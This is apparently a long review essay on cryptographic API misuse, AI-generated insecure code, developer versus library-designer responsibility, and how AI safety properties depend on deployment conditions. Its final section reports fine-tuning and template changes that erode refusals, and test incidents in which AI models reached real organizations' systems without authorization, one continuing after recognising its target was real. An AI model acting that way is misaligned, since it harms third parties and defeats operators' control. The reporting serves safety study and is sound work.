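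Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *R+R*, repeated the cryptography and TLS part of that 2024 study with newer models. They reused the original 36 prompts, which cover 12 tasks, each worded three ways, and collected 30 programs per prompt from each model. They discarded programs that didn't compile or didn't use the requested Java interface, then checked the rest with CryptoGuard and by hand. They found misuse in 58% of the usable programs from Llama 3.3 70B, which companies can run on their own computers, and 37% of those from GPT-5.5, compared with 66% for GPT-4 in the original study.

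GPT-5.5 no longer chose short keys or too few iterations, but only 20 of its 90 programs for opening a TLS connection were secure. Its results also depended heavily on the wording of the request. All 30 programs it wrote for one version of the request to encrypt text contained misuse, while none of the 60 it wrote for the other two versions did.

The test probably caused some of the misuse. Each prompt asked for a standalone program, so a program demonstrating password-based encryption needed a password to run. The tasks on deriving and storing keys produced 143 of GPT-5.5's 373 flawed programs, mostly because of hard-coded passwords. A developer who adapts such a program might replace the password, though the earlier surveys of Android apps suggest that many wouldn't.

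*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported higher rates for Python. Each of its 150 tasks had three versions: one encouraged an insecure shortcut, one did not mention security, and one asked for best practice. Seven models answered each prompt five times, and GPT-4o checked the answers against a list of 58 types of vulnerability. The share of answers with at least one vulnerability ranged from 56% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B to 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5.1 at 70%. These figures combine all three versions, although the paper's impact statement presents them as the range for prompts that asked for security. For those prompts alone, the range was 51% to 88%.

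Surprisingly, a small model did best, but the scoring may explain this. CIPHER counts vulnerabilities but doesn't test whether a program works, so a short program with few features could score well. Its list of vulnerabilities also includes hard-coding a signature algorithm in a way that makes it difficult to replace, although choosing the algorithm in advance protects JSON Web Token libraries from forged tokens. Manolov and colleagues checked 210 of GPT-4o's 15,750 verdicts by hand and estimated its accuracy at about 86%. That is accurate enough to show that flaws were common, but not to rank models with similar scores.

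The third study of generated code is harder to interpret because most of the programs didn't compile. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder to encrypt with AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, using four styles of prompt. They collected ten programs for each combination of model, cipher and prompt style, and 56 of the 240 compiled. They searched these with CodeQL, which raised only two false alarms, and with nine rules of their own.

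The paper reports vulnerabilities in 57% of the compiled programs. But all 32 of those programs had the same medium-severity fault, which was that they could crash when an encryption or decryption call failed. An attacker might use this to stop a server, but not to read or forge messages. Only two programs had a critical flaw. One had a hard-coded key, and the other, in simplified form, did this:

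```
nonce = generate_nonce()
c1 = encrypt(key, nonce, text)
c2 = encrypt(key, nonce, text, extra_data)
```

The nonce comes from a secure generator, but the program uses it twice. Both calls seem to encrypt the same text, so the reuse reveals little to an attacker. A developer who adapted the program for two different messages would encrypt both with the same keystream, as WEP did.

Elsayed and colleagues blame invented functions for 41% of the 184 programs that failed to compile. Their examples include `generate_nonce`, which exists in the library. They recommend it in their own security prompt, and the program with the repeated nonce calls it. Some of the "invented" functions were therefore probably real ones that the model called incorrectly. Developers find out about a nonexistent function as soon as they compile the program, but the compiler accepts a repeated nonce.

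None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest model tested was an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, which Lu and colleagues ran with reasoning turned off. Since misuse fell from 66% with GPT-4 to 37% with GPT-5.5, the rates for current models are probably lower, but these results don't establish how much lower.

### Asking for security and supplying documentation

CIPHER's secure prompts reduced the overall vulnerability rate only from 74% to 72%. They often prevented the flaw they mentioned, such as a constant IV, but the program would then have a different one, such as a missing authentication tag. GPT-5.1 Codex had a higher vulnerability rate when prompted to write secure code (74%) than when encouraged to take a shortcut (65%).

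Lu and colleagues found a much larger effect with GPT-5.5. They collected 2,949 passages of reference documentation, developer guides, code examples and descriptions of known misuse. For each task, a search program added the five most relevant passages to the prompt. The table shows the share of usable programs that contained misuse.

| What the model received | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
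| The task only | 58% | 37% |
| The task and a general instruction to write secure code | 53% | 18% |
| The task and five passages from the collection | 28% | 14% |

They then tried each kind of documentation separately. Complete code examples helped Llama most, while reference documentation or developer guides helped it much less and made it more likely to produce unusable programs. The developers in Acar's experiment had similar trouble turning official documentation into working code.

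GPT-5.5 did best with the descriptions of known misuse, such as a warning never to put real passwords in source code. With these, the researchers detected no misuse in any of its usable programs. The full collection was less effective because it had only 13 such descriptions, and the search program rarely selected them.

The 13 descriptions came from the same list of 13 misuse types that the researchers used for scoring, so this result shows that GPT-5.5 follows specific warnings very well, but not that it would avoid a mistake nobody had listed. However, some of the roughly 6% of programs counted as unusable may have been good solutions. GPT-5.5 sometimes switched to a different Java interface that checks certificates and host names by default, and the test rejected these programs because the task required another interface.

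Asking a model to explain the security requirements first can make its code less likely to compile. In the Rust study, some prompts began with questions about generating keys and nonces securely, followed by the request for a program. Four of the 60 resulting programs compiled, compared with 21 of 60 after a plain request. The models might describe the rule correctly but still fail to choose the right function. Each model generated ten programs per prompt at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so the effective sample is much smaller than 60.

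### Developers working with an assistant

Tests of generated code leave out the developer, who might notice a mistake or introduce a new one. Mousavi and colleagues therefore hired 44 professional Java developers through a freelancing website. Each did one task with Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without it. The tasks were to open a TLS connection and to count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, which lets a program access an account without the password. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security. Two reviewers independently checked every working or nearly working program by hand.

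| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| TLS task: working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| TLS task: average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| TLS task: programs that accepted any certificate | 2 | 1 |
| TLS task: programs that checked the host name | 0 | 0 |
| Gmail task: working programs | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Gmail task: average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Gmail task: fully secure programs | 0 | 0 |

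Copilot made developers faster and doubled the number of working Gmail programs, but it had no significant effect on security. No program in either group was fully secure, so counting secure programs couldn't show a difference between the groups, but the rates of individual faults were also nearly the same. The most common difference was therefore that Copilot users finished a working but insecure program where others finished nothing, much like the Stack Overflow group in Acar's experiment.

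Few developers asked Copilot about security. Five copied a sentence from the task that happened to mention a secure connection, and only two brought up security themselves. One of the two told Copilot to act as a security expert, and Copilot wrote code that accepted every certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. It fixed the fault when the developer asked it to check again.

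Mousavi and colleagues then asked Copilot for a security review in the 38 conversations they still had. It corrected 13 of 14 programs that used or allowed outdated versions of TLS, but added the missing host name check in only 42% of cases. It didn't mention several of the faults in the Gmail programs. Most developers would have had no reason to ask for a review, since few recognized that their programs were insecure.

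### Where one correction reaches many programs

A developer reading a Stack Overflow answer can check its date, the other answers and any comments that point out a flaw. Votes are a poor guide because some insecure answers have many. This context is lost when the developer pastes the code into a program. An AI assistant usually provides code without a source, so the developer can't tell whether it resembles current documentation or an old forum post. The developer also doesn't see that a slightly different request might have produced secure code.

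Correcting an insecure Stack Overflow answer helps everyone who reads it later. The maker of an AI assistant can likewise help future users by improving the model or adding a list of known misuses to every coding request, which seems promising given GPT-5.5's results. Neither change fixes existing programs. Researchers can search for copies of a known insecure snippet, as Fischer and colleagues did, but generated code varies more, so finding its faults probably requires a general misuse detector.

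A library's defaults can protect both copied and generated code. In the TLS task, Java checked the certificate's chain of trust automatically, and 41 of the 44 programs relied on that check. Java left the host name check to the developer, and all 44 programs omitted it. If a Java update made the host name check automatic, it could protect existing programs without any change to their code. The update might break programs that connect to servers with mismatched names, and it wouldn't help the three developers who had replaced the chain check with code that accepts any certificate.

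## Whether developers or designers are at fault

One could blame the developers in the Copilot experiment for leaving out the host name check, or blame Java's designers for not making it automatic. Researchers have argued about such cases since at least 2008. They mostly agree that libraries should change, but disagree about how much to expect of developers and their employers.

### Opposite titles, similar remedies

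Wurster and van Oorschot (2008), in *The Developer is the Enemy*, argued that application developers can't be relied on to make software secure. Most of them build programs by combining other people's libraries, and many specialize in work unrelated to security. For example, a graphic artist who writes web page templates can let attackers inject code by displaying users' text incorrectly, but it is unclear why artists should be security experts. Training every developer would be unrealistic. A much smaller group maintains the popular libraries, and one improvement to a library can protect many programs.

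Wurster and van Oorschot called developers the "enemy" to mean that designers should treat them as they already treat attackers, by asking how someone could bypass or misuse each new mechanism. They argued that a library should return an error whenever a program breaks one of its rules. They also argued that the most secure library should be the easiest to use, because developers will otherwise choose or write another one. Finally, they proposed security warnings that developers could not suppress.

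Wurster and van Oorschot's best evidence came from buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Researchers had built many tools for finding these bugs, but few were widely used. Operating systems then began loading programs at random memory addresses and preventing data from being run as code. According to Wurster and van Oorschot, these changes had a much larger effect than the tools, and most developers didn't have to do anything.

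Green and Smith (2016), in *Developers are Not the Enemy!*, blamed library designers for assuming that developers are experts who should know better. They wanted designers to write for ordinary developers instead of cryptographers, and proposed ten principles, which Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2019), in *Usability Smells*, reprint. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Build cryptography into ordinary interfaces, so that most developers never call it directly.
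2. Make the interface powerful enough for both security and other requirements.
3. Make it easy to learn without knowing cryptography.
4. Fit the way developers already work.
5. Make it easy to use without documentation.
6. Make it hard to misuse, and make misuse cause visible errors.
7. Choose safe, unambiguous defaults.
8. Provide a testing mode.
9. Make the calling code easy to read, maintain and update.
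10. Help developers explain problems to the end user.

Several of these ideas come from general software design. *Don't forget your classics* (2021) traces Green and Smith's advice back to Joshua Bloch's 2006 work on programming interfaces. The security failures described earlier illustrate them. cURL violated the sixth principle by silently accepting the value 1, and Java violated the seventh by defaulting to ECB mode. The developers who turned off certificate checks to use a test server lacked a testing mode.

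Despite their titles, the two papers recommend much the same thing. Both propose making the secure choice the easy one, and neither relies on most developers becoming experts. They differ more on how much freedom developers should have. Wurster and van Oorschot would have companies mandate tools and keep warnings permanently on. Green and Smith consider it legitimate to reduce security during testing, as the guideline summary *Usable Crypto APIs* explains. Android's settings file largely fits both positions, because it lets developers trust a test certificate, but only in debug versions of an app.

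Treating developers as attackers or as customers still affects what designers find out. Someone who treats developers as attackers would have tried to get unsafe code past Google Play's checks, which turned out to be easy. Fahl's team learned about the test servers by asking developers why they had disabled validation, as someone who treats them as customers would.

### Professional duty and deadlines

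Green and Smith write that designers of cryptographic libraries generally think developers should simply learn the rules. There is a reasonable case for this view. A company that collects users' passwords has chosen to do so, and can learn how to store them or hire someone who knows. Standards and manuals state most usage conditions. A library also can't determine which data needs protection, so someone has to recognize that a text field contains a password.

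The password experiments support only part of this argument. Some students understood hashing but still stored passwords in plain text, and they needed an instruction to store them securely more than they needed a course. Freelancers also did better when they were asked for security. This suggests that employers and clients share responsibility, because they decide what to ask for. Regulators can also hold the company responsible, as Ireland's regulator did when it fined Meta.

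Employers also decide how much time developers have and what they are rewarded for. Wurster and van Oorschot noted that developers ignore or disable security tools to meet deadlines, and that few employers measure the security of their code. Das Chowdhury, Hallett and colleagues (2021), in *Developers Are Neither Enemies Nor Users*, reviewed 72 papers from 13 years of research and found similar pressures. Companies rushed to add features, and some developers chose libraries for financial reasons. Das Chowdhury and colleagues regard attention to revenue as rational and argue that blaming developers for it is pointless.

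They also identify five mistaken beliefs behind security tools: that developers are experts, that security is easy, that everyone gives it priority, that everyone has the same needs, and that maintenance is fun. They propose that library designers, security experts and developers work together. This could work well inside one company, but it is harder to see how the maintainers of cURL or OpenSSL could collaborate with everyone who uses their code. The evidence is a review of past problems, which supports the diagnosis better than the remedy.

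### What Java developers find difficult

Nadi, Krüger and colleagues (2016), in *Jumping Through Hoops*, examined the 100 most viewed Stack Overflow questions about Java cryptography, of which 93 were relevant. Of those, 53 (57%) were about using the interface, such as which functions to call and in what order. Only 14 were mainly due to a lack of cryptographic knowledge, including one from a developer who wanted to decrypt a SHA-256 hash.

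They also surveyed 37 developers who had used Java's cryptographic libraries. Of these, 24 (65%) found their usual library hard to use, and 21 of the 24 considered themselves knowledgeable or very knowledgeable about cryptography. More developers reported frequent trouble with finding the right sequence of calls than with anything else. Nine asked for functions designed around whole tasks, such as storing a file securely, instead of separate ciphers, modes and padding schemes.

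These results fit Green and Smith's view that interfaces are too complicated, but they probably understate the lack of knowledge. People post questions when their code doesn't work, and code that misuses a primitive usually still works. Self-ratings are also unreliable. When Nadi and colleagues inspected 100 open-source projects, they found developers who had encrypted passwords instead of hashing them, and who may well have felt confident.

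### Five libraries and 256 developers

In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment to test whether simpler interfaces produce more secure code. They sent 52,448 invitations to Python developers whose addresses they found on GitHub, and 256 completed the study. Each participant was assigned, mostly at random, to one of five libraries. Three of these, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, were promoted as easy to use, while PyCrypto and M2Crypto were not.

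About half of the developers had to generate a key, store it in a password-protected file, and encrypt a text with a symmetric key. The others did similar work with public-key cryptography and also had to validate a certificate. All of them imagined they were writing an app for people who gathered sensitive information in dangerous places, so they knew security mattered.

The table compares the libraries by their odds of success on the symmetric tasks. Odds of 3 mean three successes for every failure. PyCrypto, the most popular library, is the baseline.

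| Library | Odds that a solution worked | Odds that a working solution was secure |
|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | 0.26 | 2.2 (not significant) |
| cryptography.io | 1.7 (not significant) | 19 |
| Keyczar | 0.10 | 25 |
| PyNaCl | 1.6 (not significant) | 11 |

Developers using the three simplified libraries wrote much more secure code, mainly because they had fewer chances to choose badly. All 11 developers who picked the outdated cipher DES were using PyCrypto, and nine of them mentioned blog posts or Stack Overflow answers with insecure code. The benefit may be larger than the table suggests, because the researchers accepted CBC and counter mode as secure even though neither detects tampering without a separate authentication tag.

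The last column isn't enough on its own, as the Keyczar results show. Across both kinds of task, 23 of 91 attempts with Keyczar worked and 18 of those were secure, so its users completed only about a fifth of their tasks securely. The documentation was an 11-page report with a few abbreviated examples, and one participant wrote, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." Developers assigned to Keyczar were also much more likely to quit the study, so those who remained may have been unusually persistent or skilled.

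Missing features caused many of the other failures. PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into a key, so some of its users wrote their own with a single fast hash. cryptography.io had a simple layer for symmetric encryption, but most public-key tasks required a lower-level one called "hazmat", for hazardous materials. On those tasks, the odds of a secure solution with cryptography.io fell from 19 times those with PyCrypto to about 1.5 times. Certificate validation had the worst results, with only 22% of solutions working and none secure.

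Good documentation increased the number of working programs more than it improved their security. Acar and colleagues noticed that some cryptography.io users chose a constant salt, although the manual's example used a random one. The manual didn't explain why the salt had to be random.

After writing their code, each developer looked at it again and judged whether it was secure. In 78 of 396 working solutions (19.7%), the developer judged the code secure but the researchers had found a fault. No library made this mistake significantly less common. Years of Python experience made no noticeable difference to security. A background in security seemed to help, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance. The study didn't train anyone, so this is weak evidence against training, but it suggests that ordinary programming experience is a poor substitute for it.

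### NaCl, libsodium and Tink

Daniel Bernstein and colleagues designed NaCl to leave developers as few decisions as possible. One function encrypts and authenticates a message, and the developer doesn't choose a cipher, mode or padding scheme. libsodium, a later version, is easier to install and has more features, including password hashing. PyNaCl, from the Python experiment, gives Python programs access to libsodium.

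NaCl's main encryption function still takes a nonce from the caller. The nonce is 192 bits long, so a random one is safe, but a developer can pass 24 zero bytes every time. The PyNaCl version that Acar's team tested also required the caller to supply a nonce, while later versions generate a random one if the caller omits it.

Tink, Google's successor to Keyczar, generates nonces itself, so its ordinary encryption function has no nonce parameter. It also records each stored key's algorithm, which prevents the kind of confusion that let attackers forge JSON Web Tokens. Programs can load unencrypted keys only through a separate interface with a warning in its name, which reviewers can search for. Developers still have to choose a key type, store the key safely and replace it in time. NIST's limit of 2³² messages still applies to AES-GCM keys.

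Simple interfaces have not removed all the practical difficulties. Patnaik and colleagues classified 2,491 Stack Overflow questions about seven libraries, including 42 about NaCl and 32 about libsodium. Six of those 74 were irrelevant, and 23 of the other 68 were about building the library or making it work with other software. Eight NaCl users asked which function to use. The researchers classified only one question as misuse. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the sample is small and a developer who reuses a nonce sees no error to ask about.

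Developers can also violate a usage condition without calling any function incorrectly. *When Security Meets Usability* (2026), a study of libraries for post-quantum cryptography, warns that developers could compromise keys by cloning a virtual machine. Presumably, both copies would continue from the same stored state and produce the same values, which are supposed to be used only once. A library that generates its own nonces can't prevent this unless it can detect the cloning.

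### Four questions for ten cases

The cases from earlier sections can test these positions. The last column lists who could have prevented the damage most easily, which is a more practical question than who deserves blame.

| Case | Did anyone state the condition? | Could the developer see a violation? | Could the interface have enforced it? | Who had the cheapest fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3's constant nonce | Yes | Yes, by comparing two signatures | Yes, but Sony wrote its own signing code | Sony |
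| WEP's repeated IVs and related keys | Partly, since new IVs were only a recommendation | Repeated IVs, but not the key leak | No, because the standard fixed the packet format | The standards committee |
| Repeated AES-GCM nonces in TLS 1.2 | Yes, but without clear instructions | Yes, by reading enough records | Yes, as TLS 1.3 does | TLS 1.2's designers |
| ECB mode in Java | Not in the function call | Only by encrypting repeated blocks | Yes, with a safer default | Java's library maintainers |
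| cURL's name check | Yes | Only with a genuine certificate for another domain | Yes, by rejecting the value 1 | cURL's maintainers |
| Test code left in Android apps | Yes | Only by presenting a false certificate | Mostly, with debug-only settings | Google |
| Forged JSON Web Tokens | Partly | Only by forging a token | Yes, by requiring the algorithm | Library maintainers |
| LinkedIn's unsalted hashes | Yes | Yes, by looking in the database | Only if LinkedIn had used a password library | LinkedIn |
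| Too much data under one AES-GCM key | In standards, but rarely in interfaces | No, without counting | Yes, within a single program | Library maintainers |
| Faulty random numbers on Android | Yes | Not in ordinary tests | Yes, but the interface itself was faulty | Google |

In eight of the ten cases, whoever designed or maintained the standard, library or platform could have fixed the problem most easily. This supports the remedy both papers recommend. Sony and LinkedIn are the exceptions, because changes to a library they didn't use would not have helped them. The argument from professional duty is strongest in these two cases.

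The second column shows that every case except the Java one had a warning in a relevant standard or manual, so relying on documentation looks risky. But the table includes only known failures, so it doesn't show how often written warnings work. The third column shows that many violations were easy to see for someone who already knew what to look for. A company that handles payments could reasonably pay a specialist to try a false certificate or a forged token, even if the library's maintainers should have prevented the mistake.

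Shifting responsibility to designers still leaves the problem of finding competent ones. A standards committee designed the flawed WEP protocol, and the specialist company wolfSSL repeated nonces in 2026. There are far fewer designers than application developers, so training them and reviewing their work is more realistic, but each mistake they make affects more programs.

The easiest fix at the design stage can also become disruptive later. If cURL had rejected the value 1 from the start, few people would have noticed. Once thousands of programs used it, the same change could break them. Wurster and van Oorschot accepted this disruption and pointed out that protections against buffer overflows had also forced some old programs to change.

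Responsibility can also shift after a library's maintainers publish a fix. After OpenSSL's developers added the missing error check, products with old copies of the code still needed an update that only their makers could supply and only their owners could install.

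## AI safety properties that depend on how a model is deployed

AI developers face a problem similar to that of library designers. A developer tests a model, reports a safety property, such as refusing to help with crimes, and releases the model for others to deploy. If a deployer then changes the model or runs it in conditions the tests didn't cover, the property may no longer hold, even if the report was accurate.

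More exactly, the developer measures how often a model M refuses the harmful requests in a test set under conditions C. The deployer runs a model M′ under conditions C′ and relies on the same refusal rate. This is justified only if the differences between M and M′, and between C and C′, don't affect refusals. That requirement is a usage condition, much like AES-GCM's requirement for a fresh nonce. Researchers and developers have published evidence on four such conditions: the model's weights stay the same, the prompt has a suitable format, the model runs in the environment its operators assume, and training leaves the model's written reasoning informative.

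### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Deployers often fine-tune a finished model to make it better at one job. They train it further on their own examples, such as medical questions with good answers, which changes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if every example is harmless.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave early evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on ordinary instructions and answers, sent each model 330 harmful requests, and had GPT-4 rate the replies. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. The researchers used Meta's recommended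 training settings, and Meta's guide suggested fine-tuning Llama 2 for custom products, so a deployer could violate the condition that the model's safety depended on while following Meta's guidance.

Fine-tuning also makes newer models less safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, produced 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models. Training on either of two standard instruction datasets always made the models fulfill more harmful requests. The increase was much smaller when a model trained on its own answers to the datasets' questions, so the new content seems to matter more than the act of training. Results also varied with the random seed, and one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests after training with one seed and 82% with another.

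*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data. The table shows the average refusal rate on seven tests before fine-tuning and the change afterwards in percentage points.

| Model | Before | Math | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
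| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Each change comes from a single training run, so the small ones may be noise. But the large ones show that a deployer can't predict the loss of refusals from the type of training data. Training on code removed most of one Llama model's refusals and had almost no effect on Qwen's. Seth and colleagues therefore recommend testing every model a deployer fine-tunes.

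A deployer who tests only the intended task won't notice a loss of safety. When Seth and colleagues turned Llama 3.2 3B into a clinical assistant, its score on medical exam questions stayed the same, but its refusal rate on one safety test fell 29.5 points from 87%. A single safety test can also be misleading, since the medical version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one test and 22.1% in another.

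General safety tests can also miss the risks of a particular job. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusals of ordinary harmful requests fell by only four percentage points. But its refusals of prompts that invited unlawful discrimination fell from only 8.3% to zero, and the share of its replies to these prompts that gave reasons such as sex or religion rose from an already high 67% to 96%. They describe this as a collapse, but all the percentages fit a test of just 24 prompts, in which case the fall in refusals amounts to two prompts.

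*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that one family of specialized medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the models it came from, while three others were less safe.

A model can quickly lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but this is fairly easy to reverse, unlike the leak of a signing key. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with as many as 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples. When they examined the calculations inside one such model, the signal for refusing was still there, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it in the last layers. Further training on a few examples of refusals restored the original behavior.

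### When matching the format makes things worse

Software usually inserts a user's question into a template before a chat model receives it. The template marks where the user's message starts and ends, and sometimes adds a safety prompt, which is an instruction to answer safely. Companies that host a model normally apply the template for their customers, but deployers who run a model themselves can choose the template.

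*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same weights can be safe with one prompt template and much less safe with another. Without any fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave the most harmful kind of answer to none of 400 harmful requests when the template included Meta's safety prompt, and to 16.25% of them when the template had neither the chat markers nor the safety prompt.

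This suggests that deployers should always use the format from training, but that rule fails after fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on school math problems and varied the template:

| Template in fine-tuning | Template in use | Harmful requests answered | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain chat | 2.75% | 20.3% |
| No fine-tuning | Chat with safety prompt | 0% | 6.5% |
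| Plain chat | Plain chat | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Chat with safety prompt | Chat with safety prompt | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Plain chat | Chat with safety prompt | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Including the safety prompt during both fine-tuning and deployment was less safe than leaving it out of both. The safest choice was to add it only at deployment, which lowered math scores by about three points. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model is more likely to comply with harmful requests in the format it was trained on. Deployers usually keep the same format for fine-tuning and deployment because this tends to give the best performance on their task, so this normally good practice would have made their models less safe.

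The template also matters in distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained students on harmless data and tested them all in the usual chat format. On one safety test, a small Gemma model originally answered 16% of the harmful requests. After distillation, it answered 51% if training had used the chat template and 19% if it had not. However, the student trained without the template also improved much less at following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's template, but the large rise in harmful answers on this test appeared only when the teacher and the student both used the chat format.

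Some models refuse malicious requests only when the prompt uses their normal template. In examples from *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), the reasoning model STAR-1 rejected such requests with the template but complied once the researchers removed it. They trained another model to respond consistently with and without the template, and it refused in both cases. These examples were selected, so they don't measure how often either model would fail.

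### Test environments with internet access

In 2026 two developers ran security tests with false assumptions about the test environments, and the models reached the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment that OpenAI had assumed would contain them, and that an environment run by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had internet access that Anthropic had assumed it lacked.

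Anthropic told its Claude models in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. Their task was to find a piece of secret information on another machine, and they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. wolfEngine repeated nonces for a similar reason, because the record code and the cipher each relied on the other to supply one.

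Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to unauthorized access across three organizations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a short trial of the environment would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have revealed it.

The tests were meant to measure what the models could do, so they ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses when it offers a model to the public. Anthropic writes that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", but it broke this usage condition itself.

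Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' safety training. The false prompt supports that view but doesn't fully explain what the models did. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real in its written reasoning and still continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic notes that three incidents, each with a different task, are too few to show that newer models are safer.

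### Reasoning that monitors can use

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a deployer can use a second program to check that reasoning for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that researchers at the company and elsewhere worry that changes in training could make the reasoning less informative. OpenAI tries to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that score models during training, but Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that the graders were given it in some training runs for recent models.

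Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A deployer has to trust such analyses, because only the model's developer knows how training went. Android wallet developers similarly had to trust the operating system's random number generator.

### System cards, usage policies and the EU AI Act

Developers often publish a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and known risks. A good one identifies the version tested. OpenAI's December 2024 card for its o1 model states that outside testing and the company's tests for severe risks used a nearly final version, while other safety tests used the released one. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because the later training made only small improvements, such as better formatting. That judgment is plausible, but the deployer has to trust it.

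Usage policies are less helpful to a deployer who wants to preserve a safety property. They list prohibited uses of a model, such as writing malware or committing fraud. A deployer can obey such a policy completely and still weaken the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to supply instructions that state the system's usage conditions. The instructions must describe the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

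Under Article 25, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. A lender that fine-tuned a credit assessment system might therefore have to test it and write new instructions if the change counted as substantial.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also leaves providers to work out which circumstances matter, so their instructions may omit conditions that nobody has discovered.

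### Where the comparison breaks down

"Don't reuse a nonce" and "Don't change the model's weights" are both precise conditions, but the second is too strict for most deployers, who have good reasons to fine-tune and sometimes do so without measurable harm. "Don't fine-tune in a way that weakens refusals" is more reasonable, but deployers can't tell from it what to do.

Rogaway's theorem for counter mode covers every attacker who never repeats a nonce, including attackers nobody has thought of, whereas a refusal rate covers only a sample of requests. If a model refuses all 330 requests in a test, one can be 95% confident that it would fail on less than about 0.9% (3/330) of similar requests chosen at random. But attackers don't choose requests at random, and the test sets no limit on how often the model fails on other kinds of requests.

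Lyu and colleagues added examples of refusals to the math data they used to fine-tune a model. The fine-tuned model then rejected almost all the harmful requests in tests written in a similar style, but it complied with many of 100 other requests that combined a math problem with something harmful. The original model had rejected nearly all of those 100.

A cryptographic theorem guarantees the stated security to developers who meet all its conditions, provided the underlying cipher is sound. Deployers have no comparable guarantee even if they meet all four AI conditions, because carefully worded prompts can make even unmodified models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Researchers have found these four conditions mostly through experiments and accidents, so nobody knows how many more there are.

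Cryptography also has gaps in its proofs and documentation. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, the TLS 1.2 specification gave developers no clear instructions for choosing nonces, and the proofs for WPA2 did not cover reinstalled keys, which the KRACK attack exploited. But cryptographers could describe exactly what went wrong in KRACK and how to prevent it, while researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning a model on harmless data weakens its refusals.

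Deployers of AI models can measure refusals directly with a published set of harmful requests, whereas a developer may have to read thousands of encrypted records to find a repeated nonce. The measurement is imperfect, since the two tests of the medical model disagreed, but it would have revealed most of the large losses in the table above.

### Remedies from cryptography

In most of the ten cryptographic cases compared earlier, designers or maintainers were the people who could have prevented the damage with the least effort. Developers of AI models and fine-tuning software are in a similar position and can use some of the same remedies.

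Fine-tuning software could protect a model's refusals by default. Qi and colleagues suggested mixing examples of refusals into every deployer's training data. In their tests, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 refusal examples added, the rate still rose to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 was no better.

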